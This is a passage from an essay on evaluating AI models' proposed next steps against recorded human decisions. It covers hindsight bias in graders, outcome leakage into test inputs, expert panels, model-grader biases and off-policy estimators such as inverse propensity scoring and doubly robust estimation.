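Less than half as much outcome bias is therefore enough to reverse the verdict. The same arithmetic works against the model when the recorded step succeeds. If the engineer's step had a 30% chance of success and worked, and the model's had a 60% chance but the grader now believes it would have failed, the grader wrongly favors the engineer once *w* exceeds 23%.

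Hindsight also makes the right choice look easier to find than it was. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured this with GPT-5.5 on 181 medical cases. When the model had to ask for facts about the patient one at a time, it named the right diagnosis after three requests in 33.1% of cases. The model also read each completed case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh session that saw only the top three named the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases.

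Some of that gap arose because requests came back empty or repeated a known fact. When Ling gave both conditions the same number of facts, the figure with hindsight fell to 63.0%, still almost twice the figure without it. In 65% of cases, six requests did not turn up the fact that the model ranked first once it had seen everything. The value of a test depends partly on its result, which nobody knows when choosing it. A grader that calls the configuration file the obvious first place to look may be making a judgement it could not have made from the logs alone.

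### What an evaluator can do

The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the grader. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, recommends that reviewers classifying diagnostic mistakes not be told whether the patient did well or badly. In a next-step test, the grader would see the record up to the decision point and the two proposed steps, in random order and written in the same style, without being told which one the person took. The test should mix detours with strong moves, because a grader who knows that every case is a detour already knows how the person's step turned out.

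Hiding the ending will usually make the grader less accurate. Suppose it picks the better step only 60% of the time, the rate at which Claude Fable 5 agreed with experts in the TASTE test. If a model's steps are really better at 30% of decision points, this grader would report a win rate of

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 46%.

If a model's choices are really better than the human's at 64% of decision points, the grader would report 53%. A 34-point difference between two models would shrink to about 7 points, which a test with 129 decision points could easily miss. An evaluator who knows the grader's accuracy can correct for this shrinkage, but needs many more decision points to do so precisely.

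If one grader read the whole session and passed on only the facts that the engineer could have seen, those facts would still reveal much of the outcome. The grader would be choosing which log entries were relevant while knowing how the session ended. In Ling's experiment, the facts were all true and none of them was the diagnosis, yet choosing them with the whole case in view more than doubled the rate of correct answers.

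Another remedy is to have the grader commit to a verdict before learning the outcome and give a second one afterwards. Indirect evidence suggests that an earlier answer restrains a later one. Many of Baron and Hershey's students saw the same case with both endings, remembered their first rating and repeated it. In that study, the outcome shifted ratings of the physician's bypass decision by 0.53 standard deviations, about half the effect Aiyer and colleagues found when each person saw only one ending. However, Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing such different designs. A grader who sticks to a first answer may also resist a change that the evidence justifies. The evaluator should keep both verdicts.

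Telling the grader to judge only by what the person could have known is easy, but the evidence suggests it does little to reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's experiments, such an instruction reduced the effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that chance could explain. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on that work, describes the bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view, and people can hardly correct for an influence they haven't noticed.

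Nakayashiki tried something similar with models. He added three sentences to the lesson-writing instruction, asking the model to consider whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand and reminding it that one outcome proves little. The rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a different instruction, which used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to report that nothing needed to change. Because that instruction changed two things at once, Nakayashiki cannot separate their effects.

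The design in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) would show how well an instruction to ignore the outcome works on a particular grader. A model first estimates how likely an outcome is without knowing what happened. Other sessions of the same model learn the outcome and try to reconstruct that estimate, some with the instruction and some without. The difference between the two kinds of reconstruction measures the instruction's effect, and the difference between the instructed reconstruction and the original estimate measures the distortion that remains.

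The most informative check is to grade the same pairs of steps twice, in separate sessions, with and without the ending. Suppose a model wins 65 of 129 moments when the grader cannot see the ending and 83 when it can. If 30 verdicts changed, 24 towards the model and 6 away from it, chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only about 0.1% of the time. The evaluator would then know that showing the grader the ending raised the model's win rate by 14 percentage points. For a test like Anthropic's, whose published scores come from a grader that was shown the ending, this comparison would need no new recorded sessions or model answers.

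Those 14 points would still combine bias with fair inference. To separate them, an evaluator can borrow Caplan's method and write an alternative ending for each session, keeping the engineer's step and everything before it the same. The higher memory limit fails in one version and fixes the run in the other, and both endings are equally plausible. On the assumptions used above, a grader that begins undecided should think the step 36% likely to be sound after the first ending and 67% after the second, a difference of about 30 points. If the grader instead answers 20% and 85%, the difference is 65 points, more than half of which is bias.

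This check depends on the assumed success rates, but the evaluator can ask the grader for those too, before showing it any ending. If the grader's later answers don't follow from its earlier ones, it has changed its judgment more than it can justify. False endings also supply cases in which a step's quality doesn't match its outcome, which are hard to find in real records.

If the evaluator wants to measure how good a decision was when it was made, the main score should come from a grader that cannot see the outcome. The evaluator can then use a second set of grades, made with the outcome visible, to measure how much knowing it changes the score.

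### When the ending reaches the model under test

The comparison is also unfair if the model under test has any information about the outcome when it proposes its step, because the person who made the original decision had none. Cutting the record at the decision point removes only the most obvious source of that information.

Case files written afterwards are another source, and doctors' notes provide the best measurements. Developers of AI systems for diagnosis often test them on cases drawn from hospital records. The model reads a description of the patient on arrival, but a person or another model wrote it from a discharge summary, after the doctors knew what was wrong. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) audited this practice with records of 27,489 emergency admissions, and compared different descriptions of the same patient for about a thousand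 of them. Four language models chose the right diagnosis group out of 50 in 25.4% of cases from information recorded at arrival, 39.7% from a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge summary.

Zhu and colleagues call these gaps an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail in the later texts was legitimately available at the time. The arrival records lack the patient's own account of the illness, which a doctor at the bedside would have heard. Benchmark builders usually guard against hindsight by filtering out texts that name the diagnosis, but when Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnostic terms from every version, the gaps stayed the same. The clues were in ordinary descriptions, such as "melena" (black stools) in patients with bleeding in the gut. An author who knows the diagnosis may choose to mention such details and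 leave out others.

The better descriptions raised the scores of six diagnostic agents but barely changed their ranking, so an evaluator comparing models might tolerate this kind of leak. It distorts a comparison with people far more, because the doctor saw the patient, while the model reads a description written with the answer in mind.

Logs that a program saves during the work largely avoid the problem, but it returns if the evaluator replaces a long log with a summary. Someone summarising the crashing run afterwards would almost certainly mention the colleague's configuration change, and might well omit a dozen other changes from the same week that turned out not to matter. The safest course is to give the model the original log, or to have someone who has not read the ending write the summary.

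A model trained on text written after the decision may also know how things turned out, or at least what sort of period it was. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) tested 15 models for this with monthly economic figures from 2005 onwards. Each model read one month's figures and predicted market movements, sometimes with the date and sometimes without. Jia then compared how often the models were pessimistic in crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and in calm ones.

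Adding the date alone made all six 2026 models tested more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. When Jia attached a date five and a half years off, the pessimism tended to follow the date instead of the figures. A general memory of the period was enough to cause this, even without recall of what markets had actually done, so an evaluator cannot rule out a leak just by asking the model whether it can recall the result.

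Removing dates helps, and so does choosing decisions made after the model's training data ends. Jia found that models' usable knowledge stopped up to eight months before the date their developers reported, so an evaluator who uses the reported date would err on the safe side, at least for public events like these. It is harder to tell whether private research falls outside a model's knowledge. A model might never have seen the session with the crashing run but still have learned from a later version of the same code, in which someone had corrected the setting.

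Asking a model to ignore what it knows is less dependable. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, asked older models to predict share prices they had memorised, as if from a date a year earlier. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave nearly the true price 87% of the time. An instruction not to use later information reduced this to 7% for GPT-4o, but only to 44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o was still not a good stand-in for a forecaster of the time, because its predictions were on average almost seven times as far from those of human analysts with the instruction as without it.

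People who build forecasting systems face the same difficulty, and their search tools can also let in later news. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) therefore supplemented their tests on past questions with questions from prediction markets that were still open, so nobody could know the answers. A next-step test could likewise use decisions whose outcomes are still unknown. Whenever a researcher reached a decision point, the system would ask the model for its step and store the answer where the researcher could not see it. A grader could then compare the model's step with the researcher's the same day, before anyone knew whether the researcher had taken a detour.

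## Can a panel of experts grade a step nobody took?

A grader who cannot see how the work ended must rely on judgment alone, and one person's judgment is inconsistent. The usual remedy is to ask several people who know the work and combine their answers. Doctors have reviewed each other's decisions this way for decades. A panel doesn't need a result for either step, so it can grade the recorded step and the untaken one in the same way.

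### From two proposals to one verdict

For the crashing run, an evaluator might recruit five engineers who have each fixed many such runs. The engineers read the logs up to the decision point and then two proposals, one to raise the memory limit and one to check the last configuration change. The evaluator doesn't tell them how the run ended, but does tell them who will continue the work after the proposed step, because otherwise each will imagine a different continuation.

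The raters should not know which step was the engineer's. Removing the name is not enough, because the engineer typed a command while the model wrote a paragraph of reasons. Somebody has to rewrite both in the same form and at about the same length, without improving either. The evaluator can then ask the raters to guess which proposal came from the model. If they guess correctly 80% of the time, the rewriting has not hidden the source.

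Each rater first scores both steps alone. People tend to move toward a confident colleague's view after hearing it, so five scores collected after a discussion may reflect little more than one opinion. Once the first scores are in, the raters discuss the steps so that anyone who overlooked a line in the log can learn about it. They then score again in private, and the evaluator keeps both sets of scores.

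The rule for combining the scores can decide the verdict. Suppose the five engineers rate the configuration check 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2 on a nine-point scale, and the higher memory limit 6, 6, 6, 5 and 7, in the same order. Both steps average 6, but the check has the higher median, 7 to 6, and four of the five engineers rate it higher. The fifth engineer may be mistaken, or may be the only one who knows that this kind of check can corrupt a saved copy of the run. An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing any scores, and read the dissenter's reasons.

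### Two procedures from medicine

The RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in the 1980s to judge whether doctors were using a treatment on the right patients. The organisers review the published evidence and write a long list of scenarios, each defined by a few facts such as symptoms and test results. A panel of experts, typically nine, rates the treatment in each scenario from 1 to 9, where 9 means the expected benefits greatly exceed the expected harms. The experts first rate alone, then meet with a moderator to see the spread of ratings, discuss their differences and rate again, with no pressure to agree.

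A treatment is appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if the median is 1 to 3. It is uncertain if the median falls between those ranges, or if the panel splits, whatever the median. One common definition of a split is at least three ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three of 7 to 9. If nine engineers rated the higher memory limit 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8 and 8, the verdict would be "uncertain" both because the median is 5 and because the panel split.

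The method suits untaken steps because the experts rate types of case before anyone looks up what happened to a particular patient. The same ratings therefore apply whichever treatment the doctor chose. But the panel considers only the facts on the list. If the list doesn't include whether a colleague changed the settings yesterday, the ratings cannot reflect it.

Paul Shekelle and colleagues tested the method's reliability in 1998 by giving the same scenarios to three separate panels of nine. For operations to restore blood flow to the heart, the panels agreed about 95% of the time on whether an operation was inappropriate. That sounds excellent, but inappropriate scenarios were rare, so panels would have agreed on most of them by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

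κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A version of kappa for three panels came to 0.52 for the heart operations and 0.51 for hysterectomies. The panels did much better at identifying heart operations that were necessary, with a kappa of 0.83. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate could double from one panel to another. So a careful nine-person panel can give a stable answer to one question about a decision and a shaky answer to another.

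Medical educators use script concordance testing to score a student's reasoning in cases where experts differ. Each question gives a case, an option and a new fact, and the student rates how the fact changes the option's value, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). For example, a question for engineers might read, "You are thinking of raising the memory limit, and you learn that a colleague changed the configuration yesterday." A reference panel, commonly of 10 to 20 experts, answers the same questions. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If five of ten engineers choose −1, three choose −2 and two choose 0, those answers score 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

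This scoring treats a minority view as partly right, which seems fair where several next steps are defensible. Tests of reasonable length often reach a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions rank the same students. But Matthew Lineberry and colleagues argued in 2013 that such figures leave out differences between panels. They also found that in one set of results, a student who chose the midpoint for every question would have outscored most real students. A next-step test with partial credit could have the same weakness. If a model always proposed a harmless extra check, that check would rarely be any expert's first choice, but the model would earn partial credit at almost every decision point.

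### Urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used a panel to compare doctors' decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Patients at an online urgent-care clinic run with the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai first answered about 25 questions in a chat. A system from the company K Health, which combines several machine-learning models with rules from medical guidelines, then proposed a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor saw the patient by video and made the final decisions. The doctors could see the system's proposals only by scrolling down, and nobody knows how often they did.

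The study covers 461 visits from the summer of 2024. The system and the doctor agreed in 262 of them. Four experienced physicians rated all 199 visits where the two disagreed and a random 85 where they agreed. Two raters independently spent about 20 minutes on each case and scored the system's and the doctor's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores for either the system or the doctor were more than one level apart, a third rater joined them to discuss the case, and each of the three then recorded a final score.

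With the sample weighted to represent all 461 visits, the raters called the system's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. They scored the system higher in 20.8% of cases, the doctor higher in 11.3%, and the two equal in 67.9%. The system's win rate therefore depends heavily on how ties are counted. It is 55% if each tie counts as half a win and 65% if ties are left out.

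The average kappa between raters was 0.756, which is high for judgments of this kind, but it describes the final scores, after raters who disagreed strongly had talked. The most important cases were the 199 visits where the system and the doctor differed. More than half of these, 114, needed a third rater because two experienced physicians reading the same file had rated either the system or the doctor at least two levels apart on a four-level scale.

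Several features of the design favored the AI system. The raters knew which recommendations came from it, because the two formats were too different to disguise. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped conduct the rating. The sample left out 133 visits in which the system gave no advice because its confidence was low. The scoring scale defined optimal care partly as care that follows guidelines, and K Health had built guidelines into the system. When the raters explained a serious difference, common reasons for preferring the system were that the doctor had skipped a recommended test or departed from a guideline. A doctor who departed from a guideline for a good reason but didn't mention it on the video call would have lost points, although the raters tried to consider the context.

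Other features favored the doctors. The system made its proposals from the chat alone, but the raters also read the transcript of the video visit. In some cases they preferred the doctor because the patient had changed their story on the call, or because the doctor could see that the system's diagnosis was wrong. The system lacked this information when it made its recommendation, so the two sides were in effect acting at different decision points. And if some doctors read the system's advice and improved their decisions, the doctors' ratings partly reflected that advice.

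The result is decent evidence that, for common complaints where the system was confident, its advice was at least as close to accepted practice as the doctors' decisions. Zeltzer and colleagues had no follow-up data, so they could not say whether patients would have done better with the system's advice.

### How often researchers agree about research

Research has fewer guidelines for raters to appeal to than urgent care does, so the TASTE benchmark is a closer guide to what a panel could do with the crashing run or with Anthropic's 129 detours. Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience and had them score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The schedule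 allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 53% before it, barely better than chance, and 49% after. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences held with "strong" confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. It rose to 83% when the proposals' scores also had to differ by at least two points, but this was based on fewer than 20 pairs.

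The discussion transcripts suggest why. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to a researcher not knowing about earlier work, both of which a discussion can fix. But a few minutes of talking is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

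The finished benchmark keeps only confident preferences with a wide gap. To get enough of these, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions, which brought the total to 92. They estimate human agreement at 77% by comparing the two proposals' scores, which may come from different researchers. They report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals.

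These figures describe the clear cases, which is sensible for a benchmark because it needs labels that people can trust. But an evaluator comparing a model's judgment with people's on ordinary decisions cannot discard the four-fifths of decision points where the raters were unsure. The result would cover only decisions that experts find easy to judge.

Claude Fable 5's 60% was the best score of any model tested, but it is hard to compare with the human scores because each model judged alone, while the people had talked with a colleague before giving their final scores. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points in either direction. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. These models are much better than their predecessors at most technical work, so either that ability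 does not carry over to judging proposals, or the benchmark measures a small group of researchers' tastes, which the models do not share.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how often each one is wrong, provided that every pair has a right answer and the raters make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *a*, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at a rate of

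*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 68% corresponds to an accuracy *a* of 80%. By the same formula, TASTE's 77% agreement corresponds to 87% accuracy, and the initial 53% to 62%.

Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50%, as they did for the grader who could not see the ending. If the model's step is really better at 64% of decision points and the rater is wrong 20% of the time, the measured win rate is

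0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 58%.

In general, with a true win rate *w* and an error rate *e*, the measured rate is

0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*w* − 0.5).

Random error multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*, which is 0.6 here. The same factor applies above and below 50%, so a model with a true win rate of 36% would score 42%. Random error therefore never makes the worse chooser score better on average, although it makes a mistaken ranking more likely in a small sample.

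The formula can also recover a true figure from a measured one. If the grader in Anthropic's test made random errors at 20% of moments, Claude Mythos Preview's measured 64% on the detours would correspond to a true figure of 73%, and the models' measured 20% on the strong moves would correspond to zero. The model would still break even with the researchers if detours made up 68% of the moments, because random error doesn't change a figure of 50%.

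Adding raters quickly reduces this kind of error. The table shows how often a majority is wrong, first when each rater errs 20% of the time and then on misleading decision points, where each errs 60% of the time.

| Raters | Majority wrong, if each errs 20% of the time | Measured win rate, if the true rate is 64% | Majority wrong, if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 58% | 60% |
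| 3 | 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 62% | 68% |
| 9 | 2% | 63% | 73% |

The last column illustrates one half of the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. When most people are wrong about a question, a larger panel is more likely to get it wrong. If the logs contain a prominent memory warning that has nothing to do with the crash, most engineers may prefer the higher limit, and a panel of nine is then more likely to choose it than a single engineer.

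Adding raters doesn't reduce errors that every rater makes. Suppose the model's step is better half of the time, but its proposals read so well that the whole panel wrongly prefers them at a fifth of the decision points where the person's step was better. The model then scores 60% instead of 50%, however large the panel is.

### Shared errors on the road

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the self-driving car company Waymo in which a panel of raters may share an error of this kind. Waymo selected 4,021 short recordings of rare and difficult driving situations, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Raters find the moment in each recording when the car had to make an important decision. A model generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three to score.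 One must be a good choice, and the others should be different manoeuvres. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a serious fault, such as being unsafe or reacting too late, and 1 for a minor one, such as needless braking. Raters can take off more when a path has several faults.

To judge a path the car never took, raters play the recording forward and watch how the car would have interacted with other road users on that path. But those road users were reacting to what the car really did. Suppose the car braked, and a cyclist responded by pulling out in front of it. A path on which the car keeps its speed now appears to hit the cyclist, who might well have waited if the car had not braked. Adding more raters would not correct the mistake, because they would all see the same collision. The recording also shows raters what happened next, which the car's software had to predict.

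The test does have a practical advantage, which is that nobody needs to convene a panel for each new model. A program compares the model's path with the three that people have rated. If the path stays close enough to one of them, it gets that path's score *s*. Otherwise, the score falls to

*s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1),

where *r* is the distance between the paths divided by the allowed distance, taken either sideways or along the road, whichever gives the larger value. Three seconds ahead, at speeds above about 40 km/h, the allowance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. A path 1.3 metres to the side of one rated 10 therefore scores about 5. The program keeps the best match among the three, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

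A model that finds a good manoeuvre nobody rated gets the minimum of 4 points, the same as one that turns the wrong way. Xu and colleagues show a path between two rated manoeuvres, staying in lane and changing lane, that received this score. The model was also driving fast, so the low score may be fair, but the program would have given it even if the path had been safe. A next-step test that compared a model's proposal with a short list of steps rated in advance would have the same problem, and it would matter more because research offers far more possible next steps than a road does.

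Xu and colleagues tested the score by adding features to a driving model that should help in rare situations, including more cameras and more relevant training data. The score rose with each addition, from 7.14 to 7.39. It also differed from a simple measure of how closely a model copies the recorded drive. One entry to Waymo's public competition copied the recording more closely than most but got one of the lower rater-based scores, so the ratings contain information that the recorded step alone does not.

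However, the leading systems have similar scores. The entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99, a range of less than half the penalty for one minor fault. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two of the best published methods at 7.84 and 7.856. A different set of raters could easily reverse the order of scores this close.

### Is there anything better than agreement?

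Members of a panel may agree because they are right or because they had the same training. For example, engineers who trained on machines that were always short of memory would agree that memory is the first thing to check, and a newcomer who disagreed would look unreliable.

There is still a serious case for panels. No single result reveals how good a step was at the time, so somebody has to judge what the logs justified, and people who have read many such logs are best placed to do it. Courts deciding whether a doctor was negligent also rely heavily on other doctors' testimony about what a competent colleague would have done. On this view, a panel's considered verdict is the closest thing to a correct answer that exists, and it is a mistake to ask whether the panel is "really" right.

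The defence is stronger for a single decision than for many. If, over hundreds of comparable cases, steps that the panel rated highly succeed no more often than steps it rated poorly, the panel doesn't know what makes a step good. Its ratings are implicit forecasts, so they can be checked across many cases. Evaluators should therefore have panels rate some steps that somebody then carries out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgment by running the experiments instead of using raters. The best model there, Claude Opus 5.5, matched strong human attempts with less than half the computing power. *TasteVal*'s tasks are different from TASTE's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat agreement with experts as a measure of research skill.

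Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the odds. One engineer may prefer a step with a 60% chance of a quick fix, while another may prefer a slower test that is certain to find the fault. Neither is wrong, because they value time and certainty differently. Taking the majority view would hide this difference. The evaluator can ask raters to estimate each step's chance of success and the time it would take separately, then apply one stated set of values to all the estimates.

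### Models as a cheap panel

Three people spending 20 minutes on each of Anthropic's 129 detours would need 129 hours, and would need them again for every new model. A model can grade all of them in minutes, which is why most next-step tests will probably use one. An evaluator can run the model nine times and take a vote, but runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors in *n* scores have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

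*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. With ρ = 0.8, nine runs are worth about 1.2 graders. Models from different companies should do better, although they learn from much of the same text and so share some errors too.

Some biases in model graders have little to do with the merits of a step. In the TASTE tests, Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Grading each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this problem. Another bias was harder to remove. The models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues deleted the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 of them. As with knowledge of the ending, withholding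 information from a grader seems to work better than telling the grader to ignore it.

Anthropic's strong moves put a rough limit on how far its Claude grader can have favored other Claude models. Removing names may not prevent this bias, since a grader could favor a familiar way of reasoning or writing without being told whose it is. An evaluator can test for the bias more directly by having graders from several companies judge the same pairs. If Claude models do better under a Claude grader than under the others, and GPT models do better under a GPT grader, the graders are probably favoring models from their own family.

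Labels can distort grades as well. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale reported in 2025 that four language models largely agreed in their ratings of short texts when given no information about the author, but that attributing the texts to a Chinese author lowered the ratings, even those from a Chinese model. The texts were about social and political topics, so the effect may differ in size for engineering decisions. An evaluator can measure the effect there by assigning labels at random. If a grader judges the same 129 pairs twice, and the model's step wins 70 times under the label "engineer" and 58 times under the label "AI", the label alone has changed the win rate by 9 points.

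A grader's earlier scores can bias its later ones toward them. Rickard Stureborg and colleagues found this in 2024 when they asked models that are now long out of date to rate several qualities of a text in one answer. A grader that judges nine models' proposals for the same crash in one session might similarly compare each proposal with the previous one instead of with the engineer's step. Starting a fresh session for every pair avoids this with little extra work.

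A model grader's remaining errors need not be random, but the evaluator can estimate them by having a human panel judge a random sample of the same pairs. Let *e*₁ be the share of the model's rightful wins that the grader gives to the person, and *e*₂ the share of the person's rightful wins that it gives to the model. If the measured win rate is *m*, the corrected one is

(*m* − *e*₂) / (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂).

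With a measured rate of 64%, *e*₁ = 10% and *e*₂ = 25%, the corrected rate is 60%. Swapping the two error rates would make it 83%, so it matters which error is more common. The sample has to be large enough to measure both rates, and it has to include both detours and strong moves, because a grader may be biased differently on each. The correction also assumes that the human panel's verdicts are correct. If the same well-written proposal misleads both the panel and the model grader, comparing their verdicts will not reveal the mistake.

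## Can records of past decisions be reweighted to value other choices?

Nobody checked the configuration first on the night of the crashing run, but some other engineers did when they faced similar crashes. Their results are evidence about the untaken branch that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which step looked more promising. Off-policy evaluation uses such evidence to estimate how well one policy would do from results collected while people followed another.

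### Giving more weight to rare choices

A company might have records of 100 similar crashes. Its engineers raised the memory limit in 90 of them and checked the configuration in the other 10, and 7 of those 10 checks led to a fix. The natural estimate is that always checking the configuration would lead to a fix 70% of the time.

That average is fair only if the engineers who checked the configuration faced the same mix of crashes as everyone else, which is unlikely. Suppose there were 200 crashes, half of them within a day of a configuration change. Engineers checked the configuration in 50 of those 100 cases and found a fix in 40. In the other 100 cases, they checked it in only 10 and found a fix in 2. Overall, 42 of the 60 checks worked, which is 70% again, but engineers mostly checked when checking was likely to help. Always checking would work 80% of the time after a recent change and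 20% of the time otherwise, for an average of 50%.

Inverse propensity scoring recovers the right figure by giving more weight to choices that people rarely made. The propensity of an action is the probability that the recorded decision-maker would take it in a given situation. Here the propensity to check was 50% after a recent change and 10% otherwise. For record *i*, write *x*ᵢ for the situation, *a*ᵢ for the action and *r*ᵢ for the result, which is 1 for a fix and 0 for no fix. Write μ(*a* | *x*) for the propensity and π(*a* | *x*) for the probability that the new policy would take the same action. The estimate is

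(1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / μ(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

The fraction is the record's weight. A policy of always checking never raises the limit, so records in which the engineer did that get a weight of 0. A check after a recent change gets 1/0.5 = 2, because it also stands in for a similar crash where the engineer did something else. Any other check gets 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is then

(40 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 50%.

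To see why this works in general, let *q*(*x*, *a*) be the average result of action *a* in situation *x*. People take that action with probability μ(*a* | *x*), so the average contribution of a record from situation *x* is

Σₐ μ(*a* | *x*) × [π(*a* | *x*) / μ(*a* | *x*)] × *q*(*x*, *a*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) × *q*(*x*, *a*).

The propensities cancel, leaving the new policy's average result in that situation. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many possible sets of records. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces the method to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson, who were working on surveys in which some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

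The cost is precision. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of record *i*. In the set of 100 crashes, ten records have a weight of 10 and the rest have 0, so the effective sample size is 100² / (10 × 100) = 10. The estimate of 70% is as uncertain as any figure from ten cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 89%. In the set of 200, engineers checked 60 times, but the uneven weights make those checks worth only about 33.

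Even a precise estimate gives only a policy's average value. It doesn't show what would have happened on one particular night, for which the success rates still give only the bounds described earlier.

### Predicting results as well as reweighting them

Inverse propensity scoring can produce impossible estimates. If the propensity to check is 10%, but by chance engineers checked in 15 of 100 crashes and succeeded in 11, the estimated success rate is 11 × 10 / 100 = 110%. Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which gives 110 / 150 = 73%. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded results and usually makes it steadier, but adds a small bias that shrinks as records accumulate. It doesn't add information, so if one record has nearly all the weight, the estimate will be close to that record's result.

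The direct method uses no weights. The evaluator fits a model *r̂*(*x*, *a*) that predicts the result of each action in each situation, then averages its predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. This uses every record and gives stable estimates, but they are only as accurate as the predictions. A model that ignored whether the configuration had changed recently would predict a 70% success rate for every check, and the evaluator would conclude that always checking succeeds 70% of the time.

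The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's figure and corrects it with the weighted errors of the predictions:

(1/*n*) Σ [ *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, π) + *w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)) ],

where *r̂*(*x*ᵢ, π) is the predicted result of following the new policy. With the careless model, the starting figure is 70%. After recent changes, the model predicted 35 fixes from 50 checks and there were 40, an error of 5 with a weight of 2. In the other crashes it predicted 7 and there were 2, an error of −5 with a weight of 10. The correction is (10 − 50) / 200, or −20 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 50%.

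A good prediction model can also make up for wrong propensities. If an evaluator used the overall share of checks, 30%, as the propensity in every crash, inverse propensity scoring alone would give 70%. Adding a good prediction model would leave no errors for the faulty weights to magnify.

| Predictions | Propensities | Direct method | Inverse propensity scoring | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
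| Right | Right | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong | Right | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Right | Wrong | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, all three methods agree but are wrong, because the evaluator left the same fact out of both the predictions and the propensities. This mistake is likely in practice, since evaluators usually build both from the same list of recorded facts. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, advises researchers to report several estimators but to treat their agreement as a diagnostic rather than a reason to ignore the assumptions they share.

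### What the records have to contain

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that in each situation people sometimes took the action the new policy would take. If engineers had never checked the configuration without a recent change, the 200 crashes would contain no evidence about half of the policy's decisions. Inverse propensity scoring would return 40%, in effect counting the missing half as failures. Self-normalised weights would return 80%, in effect assuming that the missing half resembles the rest. The direct method would return whatever its model extrapolated. The true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and none of these estimates would come with a warning. Collecting more records of the same engineers wouldn't help, as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out for logs that never contain a given action.

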